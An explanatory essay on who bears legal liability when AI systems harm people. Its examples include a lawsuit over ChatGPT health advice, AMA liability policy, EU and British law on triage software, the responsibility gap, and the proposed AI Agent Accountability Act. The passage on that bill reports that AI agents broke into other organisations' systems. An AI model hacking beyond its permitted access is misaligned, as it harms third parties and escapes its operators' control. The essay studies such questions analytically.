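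His third theory is that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. If he is right, a disclaimer may not help much, since an unlicensed person can't lawfully treat patients even if they say they aren't a doctor. OpenAI can answer that general health information isn't treatment, even when a user acts on it. That answer is weaker if the conversations resembled a personal treatment plan. Since January 2026, California has also barred AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, but Winters's conversations took place in 2025.

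OpenAI's public defence is that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. OpenAI displays a standing disclaimer in ChatGPT and states in its terms that users shouldn't treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. A jury may find this defence persuasive for a single answer, but it would be less persuasive if, as Winters alleges, ChatGPT stopped recommending a doctor as the months went on.

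In a suit filed in San Francisco in late July 2026, Winters seeks damages and, according to Reuters, a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. That could backfire if the chatbot cut off a frightened person before explaining where to go. He also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health until outside auditors have checked its safety. OpenAI widened access to the product within days of the suit. No court has yet ruled on his theories.

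Other cases may settle some of these questions sooner. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a Texas couple sued in May over their son's fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and New York's attorney general leads a group of states that has demanded the company's records. State officials can investigate a pattern across many users without proving what caused one person's illness.

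### Who should carry the risk

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, wants to shift liability away from its members. In its March survey, 81% of doctors said they used AI at work, and they ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in it (AMA, 2026).

The American Medical Association's October framework for AI agents assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). A separate brief on liability divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This makes economic sense, because a doctor who can't inspect or change a model can't make it safer, however large the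 damages.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Suppose a jury awards the woman $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the developer. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it reimburses the developer's $700,000 share and bears the whole loss. The woman receives the same amount either way, but the developer loses much of its financial reason to fix the flaw.

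On November 9, 2026, the AMA went further and adopted a policy calling for new laws that, according to Bettelheim, would protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use. The policy also seeks protection for doctors who decline to use a tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

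Hospitals partly agree. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring AI systems, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". But they still disagree with doctors about who pays when a hospital makes a tool compulsory. Anderson describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them. He told Tanner that, for now, the health system is responsible.

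Device makers have responded mostly by discussing regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This doesn't address the AMA's argument. If developers face little monitoring after a product goes on sale, patients will have even more trouble proving that it was defective.

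Patient advocates worry that a shield for doctors could leave victims with nobody to sue. The risk is greatest when the AI was right. If it flagged the woman's sepsis and the doctor dismissed the alert, she has no claim against the developer, because the product worked. If the law also protects the doctor's decision to reject the advice, she may get nothing. Under a narrower law, rejecting an AI's advice wouldn't be negligent in itself, but she could still argue that any competent doctor would have acted on her symptoms.

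She could face a similar gap when the AI was wrong. A shield would leave her to sue the developer, and if federal device law blocked that claim, no one would pay. Even if it didn't, she would have to prove a defect in a complex model, which could cost far more than proving that a doctor overlooked a fever. Compulsory insurance would help only if she won, since it ensures that the developer can pay a judgment. A shield would be fairer to patients if it applied only where they had a workable claim against someone else.

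### Developers that accept liability

Unlike most developers, Digital Diagnostics, the maker of LumineticsCore, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the device's wrong diagnoses when clinic staff use it as directed. It doesn't accept liability if a clinic uses the wrong camera or fails to arrange treatment after a positive result. It makes sense for the company to accept liability for the device's errors because a primary care doctor who can't read a retinal photograph would have no way to catch them.

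A narrow task also makes insurance affordable. The expected cost of liability for each examination is

chance of an error × chance that the error causes a compensable injury × average compensation

Suppose one examination in 1,000 produces a serious error, one such error in 50 leads to a successful claim, and the average payment is $300,000. The expected cost is then $6 per examination, which the company can add to its price.

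The same calculation explains why a chatbot company might resist liability. According to Reuters, 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. If even one in a million of them suffered an injury worth $300,000, OpenAI would owe $12 million a day, or about $4.4 billion a year. That isn't a good argument against liability, because the 40 people injured each day would otherwise bear the cost themselves.

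Doctronic, the prescription company in Utah's pilot, seems to both accept and reject liability. Tanner reports that the company has obtained malpractice insurance, and that Anderson sees this as a possible sign that more technology companies will share liability. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm from its products, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

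Doctronic's malpractice insurance may do little for patients if its disclaimer is valid, because such insurance generally pays what the company legally owes, and a valid disclaimer could reduce that to nothing. The insurance would then mainly cover Doctronic's legal costs and any damages it owed if a court refused to enforce its terms. Some courts would refuse. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court struck down a hospital's requirement that patients give up the right to sue for negligence, because people who need care can't bargain over such terms. Utah courts don't have to follow that decision, but the state could remove the doubt by requiring any company that prescribes without sign-off to drop such disclaimers as a condition of its permission.

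### Triage under European and British law

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. Software that ranked the woman in a hospital queue would clearly qualify. A general chatbot might not, because classification depends on what the provider intends the software for, and OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't for diagnosis.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting, and the article doesn't require a nurse to approve every ranking. Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard on its own, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani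 trial followed bad advice.

Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. According to Cognizant, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs could help the woman find out how the system ranked her, which would otherwise be difficult.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for triage and other listed uses, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027. The new date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which may include triage software sold as a medical device. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the change. The Act itself does not compensate patients, so the woman would have to sue under her country's negligence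 law or, for newer products, under national laws that implement the EU's new product liability directive.

As of late 2026, Britain has no special liability law for medical AI, so ordinary negligence rules apply. NHS hospitals are liable for their staff's negligence, and a state-run scheme pays successful claims, so a patient doesn't depend on an individual doctor's insurance. The patient still has to prove negligence. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the same decision and that opinion has a logical basis.

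The best guide to liability for automated triage may be a British case that did not involve AI. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury went to an emergency department, where a receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, but a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable, although the receptionist had no medical training and the patient had chosen to leave. A hospital whose software wrongly told a patient that she could safely wait would have difficulty arguing that the statement was only administrative or that going home was her own choice.

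Claims against a British developer are less certain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it predates most medical software, and it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product. The Law Commission for England and Wales has been reviewing the Act. Until the question is settled, a patient whose skin cancer DERM had labelled benign might find it easier to sue the NHS trust that chose to discharge patients without a dermatologist's check. The trust could reply that NICE had approved this use and that no triage method catches every cancer.

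## Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

The investor with 400 unwanted shares and the patient who lost her leg may both receive no compensation, but that doesn't mean nobody was responsible. "Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who must explain it, or who must pay. Suppose a hospital porter faints and his trolley hits and injures a patient. He caused the injury but doesn't deserve blame. The hospital must find out what happened and explain it to the patient, and the law determines whether it must also pay.

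An AI system can cause harm, but there is little point in blaming it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, explains that blame and punishment make sense only for someone they can affect. People and organisations therefore have to take the blame, explain what happened and pay for the harm.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which no person deserves blame. His argument has three premises:

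1. A person deserves blame for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a learning machine, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned from its surroundings.
3. People will keep using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

If all three are true, these machines will keep causing harm for which nobody deserves blame.

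When an ordinary product causes harm, it is usually clear who is responsible. A person who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But nobody can write down in advance everything a learning machine will do, so its user doesn't get the control that a manual normally provides.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its programmers made it err towards false alarms. When it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, the programmers can say they chose the less dangerous kind of error. Requiring a senior pathologist to check each result would defeat the program's purpose.

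The second premise is most convincing for machines that keep learning while in use. A retail trading agent or a skin cancer tool normally doesn't change between updates, so its developer can test the same model thousands of times before release. These tests can't cover every message a customer might type, but they give the developer more knowledge and control than Matthias assumes.

### Choosing to take the risk

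The handbook chapter argues against the first premise. If a man with epilepsy has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist, he can't control the car at that moment. He can still deserve blame, because he knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. A customer who leaves a trading agent running overnight is in a similar position. She can't know which order will go wrong, but she knows one might, and she chose the agent's spending limit.

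Matthias rejected one version of this reply, arguing that knowing 97% of learning lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. This seems to dismiss error rates too quickly. A hospital that knows its software misses 10% of emergencies can't tell which patients the software will miss, but it can use that rate to decide whether a nurse should watch the waiting room.

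Still, knowingly taking a risk isn't enough to deserve blame. Every driver knows they could kill someone, yet few people would blame a careful driver when a child runs into the road. The man with epilepsy deserves blame if his doctor had told him not to drive, but hardly if he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him. The reply therefore works only when somebody took an unreasonable risk. The chapter also accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

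The law can make someone pay without deciding who deserves blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity and responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had said, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. He also mentioned insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

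### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that a person with little control takes the blame for a whole system's failure. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

*This morning's Observer column* applies the term "moral crumple zone" to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and found no basis for criminal charges against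 the company. The term can apply to her even though she was partly at fault, because it requires only that a person's share of the blame be larger than their share of the control.

A physician with 29 seconds to approve each AI decision would be in much the same position. Automation bias makes her likely to miss errors, but her name is on the approval. A company that fears liability has a reason to add such a reviewer even if she catches almost no errors.

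Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, because people may look for someone to blame even when nobody deserves much blame. They may choose the reviewer, who is easier to find than the engineer who chose the training data.

### When everyone followed procedure

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy $400 of a stock priced at $20 a share and sets a spending cap of $1,000. The broker executes the order, but a network fault loses the confirmation. The agent resubmits the order four minutes later, and the broker executes it again because its duplicate check covers only the previous minute. She now has 40 shares instead of 20. The price falls to $15 before she notices, so she loses $100 on the 20 extra shares.

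The developer had run its standard tests, the broker's check had worked as designed, and the customer had set a sensible cap. But following a procedure doesn't excuse whoever wrote a bad one. Engineers have long known that confirmations can get lost. A common remedy is to give each order a unique number and reuse it on a second attempt, so that the broker can recognise the repeat. If the developer left this out, it made an ordinary design mistake, which leaves no gap in responsibility. Requiring the customer's approval might not have helped, because the second confirmation card would have shown exactly the purchase she wanted. But the requirement would have let the broker say that she had approved both purchases.

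The triage case is harder. A hospital tests its software on its own patients and chooses a threshold that catches 90% of emergencies, because a lower one would produce more false alarms than staff could handle. A woman with sepsis scores just below the threshold. A nurse checks the waiting room every half hour, as the protocol requires, but the woman collapses between checks.

If the threshold and the protocol were reasonable, nobody deserves blame. The hospital expected to miss one emergency in ten, and this patient's was one of them. Autonomy did not create this gap in responsibility, since a good triage nurse also misses some emergencies without being negligent. The hospital still owes the patient an explanation of why it chose that threshold, what the software measured and how many other emergencies the software misses. The nurse risks being blamed for the software's error because they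 were the last member of staff to see her.

### What each liability rule encourages

Suppose 10,000 customers use the agent that can place the same order twice. Each year 2% of them lose an average of $500 to this fault, for a total of $100,000. The developer can add unique order numbers for $20,000 a year, which would prevent 90% of the losses. Customers could instead check every order, which would take each of them $15 worth of time a year and prevent 60% of the losses, saving an average of $6 per customer. The developer should therefore fix the fault, and customers shouldn't bother checking.

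Whether the developer does so depends on who bears the loss:

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the fix | Developer's yearly cost with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Customers bear their own losses | $0 | $20,000 |
| Negligence | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance, priced by risk | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| A compensation fund that ten similar developers pay for equally | $100,000 | $111,000 |

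Brokers' terms mostly put the loss on customers, so the developer has no direct reason to spend the $20,000. Competition could give it a reason, but only if customers can tell which agents have the fault. The developer can also use its own terms to shift losses to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

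Under *negligence*, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand proposed requiring a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Here the fix costs $20,000 and is expected to prevent $90,000 of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. Once the developer has added the fix, customers bear the remaining $10,000.

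*Strict liability* makes the developer pay even if it was careful. The developer still adds the same fix, but also has a reason to look for ways no court has thought of to prevent the remaining losses. The cost would raise each customer's price by about $1 a year, but customers would have less reason to be careful themselves.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. In the double purchase, that party is the developer, so the result is the same as under strict liability. If a customer lost money because she had connected the agent to her retirement savings despite a clear warning, she would probably bear the loss. The rule is sensible, but courts would have to work out who could have prevented each kind of error at the lowest cost, and the parties wouldn't always know the answer beforehand.

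Compulsory insurance encourages the fix only if the insurer charges less to developers that have made it. With a flat premium, the developer would again save nothing by spending $20,000 on the fix.

A compensation fund can pay customers without a lawsuit. But if ten developers share the cost equally, a developer that prevents $90,000 of losses cuts its own contribution by only $9,000. Funds are better suited to harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented, like the missed sepsis. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines through such a fund since the 1980s, using money from a small tax on each dose.

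Small claims weaken both negligence and strict liability. Few people will sue over $500, and in this example the developer would save money by leaving the fault in place if fewer than 22% of the affected customers claimed. A regulator that could order refunds for everyone would avoid this problem.

Strict liability can also discourage better technology if it applies only to machines. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis. Nurses would miss 100 cases, but only 20 through negligence, while software would miss 50. If the hospital pays for every miss by software but only for negligent misses by nurses, it faces 50 claims with the software and 20 without it. It would save money by keeping the nurses, even though they would miss 50 more cases. Making the developer pay doesn't remove the problem, since the developer would charge the hospital more. A fairer rule would compensate patients for every miss,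 whether by nurses or software, or impose liability for the software's misses only when it did worse than a competent nurse.

### Proving what went wrong

Every rule except a no-fault fund requires the injured person to show what the system did, but it may be impossible to examine an AI system as it was at the time. The developer may have updated or retired the model, and a new version may answer the same question correctly. Even the original model can give different answers to identical prompts. If it makes a particular error one time in 20, ten reruns have a 60% chance of all being correct. The developer could present those reruns as evidence that the model works, although they are weak evidence.

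A useful log would record the model version, its settings, the full prompt, any data the model fetched, each action it took and each reply it received. In the double purchase, investigators would need the record of orders and replies to see that an order was never confirmed, because the conversation would show only a correct instruction and the model's message confirming the purchase.

Several parties may hold part of this record. Dickinson Wright lists the model's developer, the vendor that packaged it, the business that deployed it and the employee who switched it on. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. The handbook chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep without closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was unsafe. Many people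 were responsible, but it was hard to work out each one's share. This is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, but a patient who can't prove which company made the error may still get no compensation.

### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes a form of strict liability for physical injury and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

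The directive largely resolves, in law, the problem Matthias raised. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so one missed case of sepsis still wouldn't prove a defect. A chatbot company may also have a defence that a triage developer lacks. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so the company could argue that bad medical advice is information rather than faulty software.

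The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, lists three situations in which a court presumes a defect: the company refuses to disclose evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. The company can try to rebut each presumption. A court can also presume a defect or causation if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

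A claim could still fail because logs are missing. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for just six months, while a patient generally has three years to sue. If the hospital had lawfully deleted the logs before the patient sued, the presumption for refusing to disclose evidence probably wouldn't apply.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it compensates only natural persons. It leaves purely financial losses, such as trading losses, to national contract and negligence law. The patient who lost her leg could therefore claim under the directive, but the customer who lost $100 on 20 extra shares would have to rely on national law.

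Each member state has to put the directive into its own law, also by December 9, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Claimants need to check whether their country has done so. If it is late, a patient generally can't use the directive itself against a private company and would have to rely on the country's older product liability law in the meantime.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

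The AI Agent Accountability Act, a proposed American law, is narrower than its name suggests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill limited to offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

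The bill would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them. Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The developer provision would avoid this problem by basing liability on what the company knew or had reason to know about the agent's abilities, instead of on what it intended.

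Whose recklessness counts is less clear for operators. MeriTalk's wording suggests that the agent must be reckless, though software has no state of mind in the usual legal sense. In an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That standard would be much easier for a court to apply.

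The bill would not cover the double purchase or the missed sepsis, because the agent had permission to use the account and the triage software did not hack anything. Hawley has spoken of agents that "crash a hospital ER", but that refers to disabling the ER's computers, not to misjudging a patient.

The AI LEAD Act of 2025, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced, would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims when they cause harm, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act aims to give consumers' agents access to online platforms. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) list liability for an agent's mistakes among the bill's open questions, such as when an agent books a far more expensive hotel than its user expected.

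On November 18, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the AI Agent Accountability Act as a proposal. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and Hawley and Murphy would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI.
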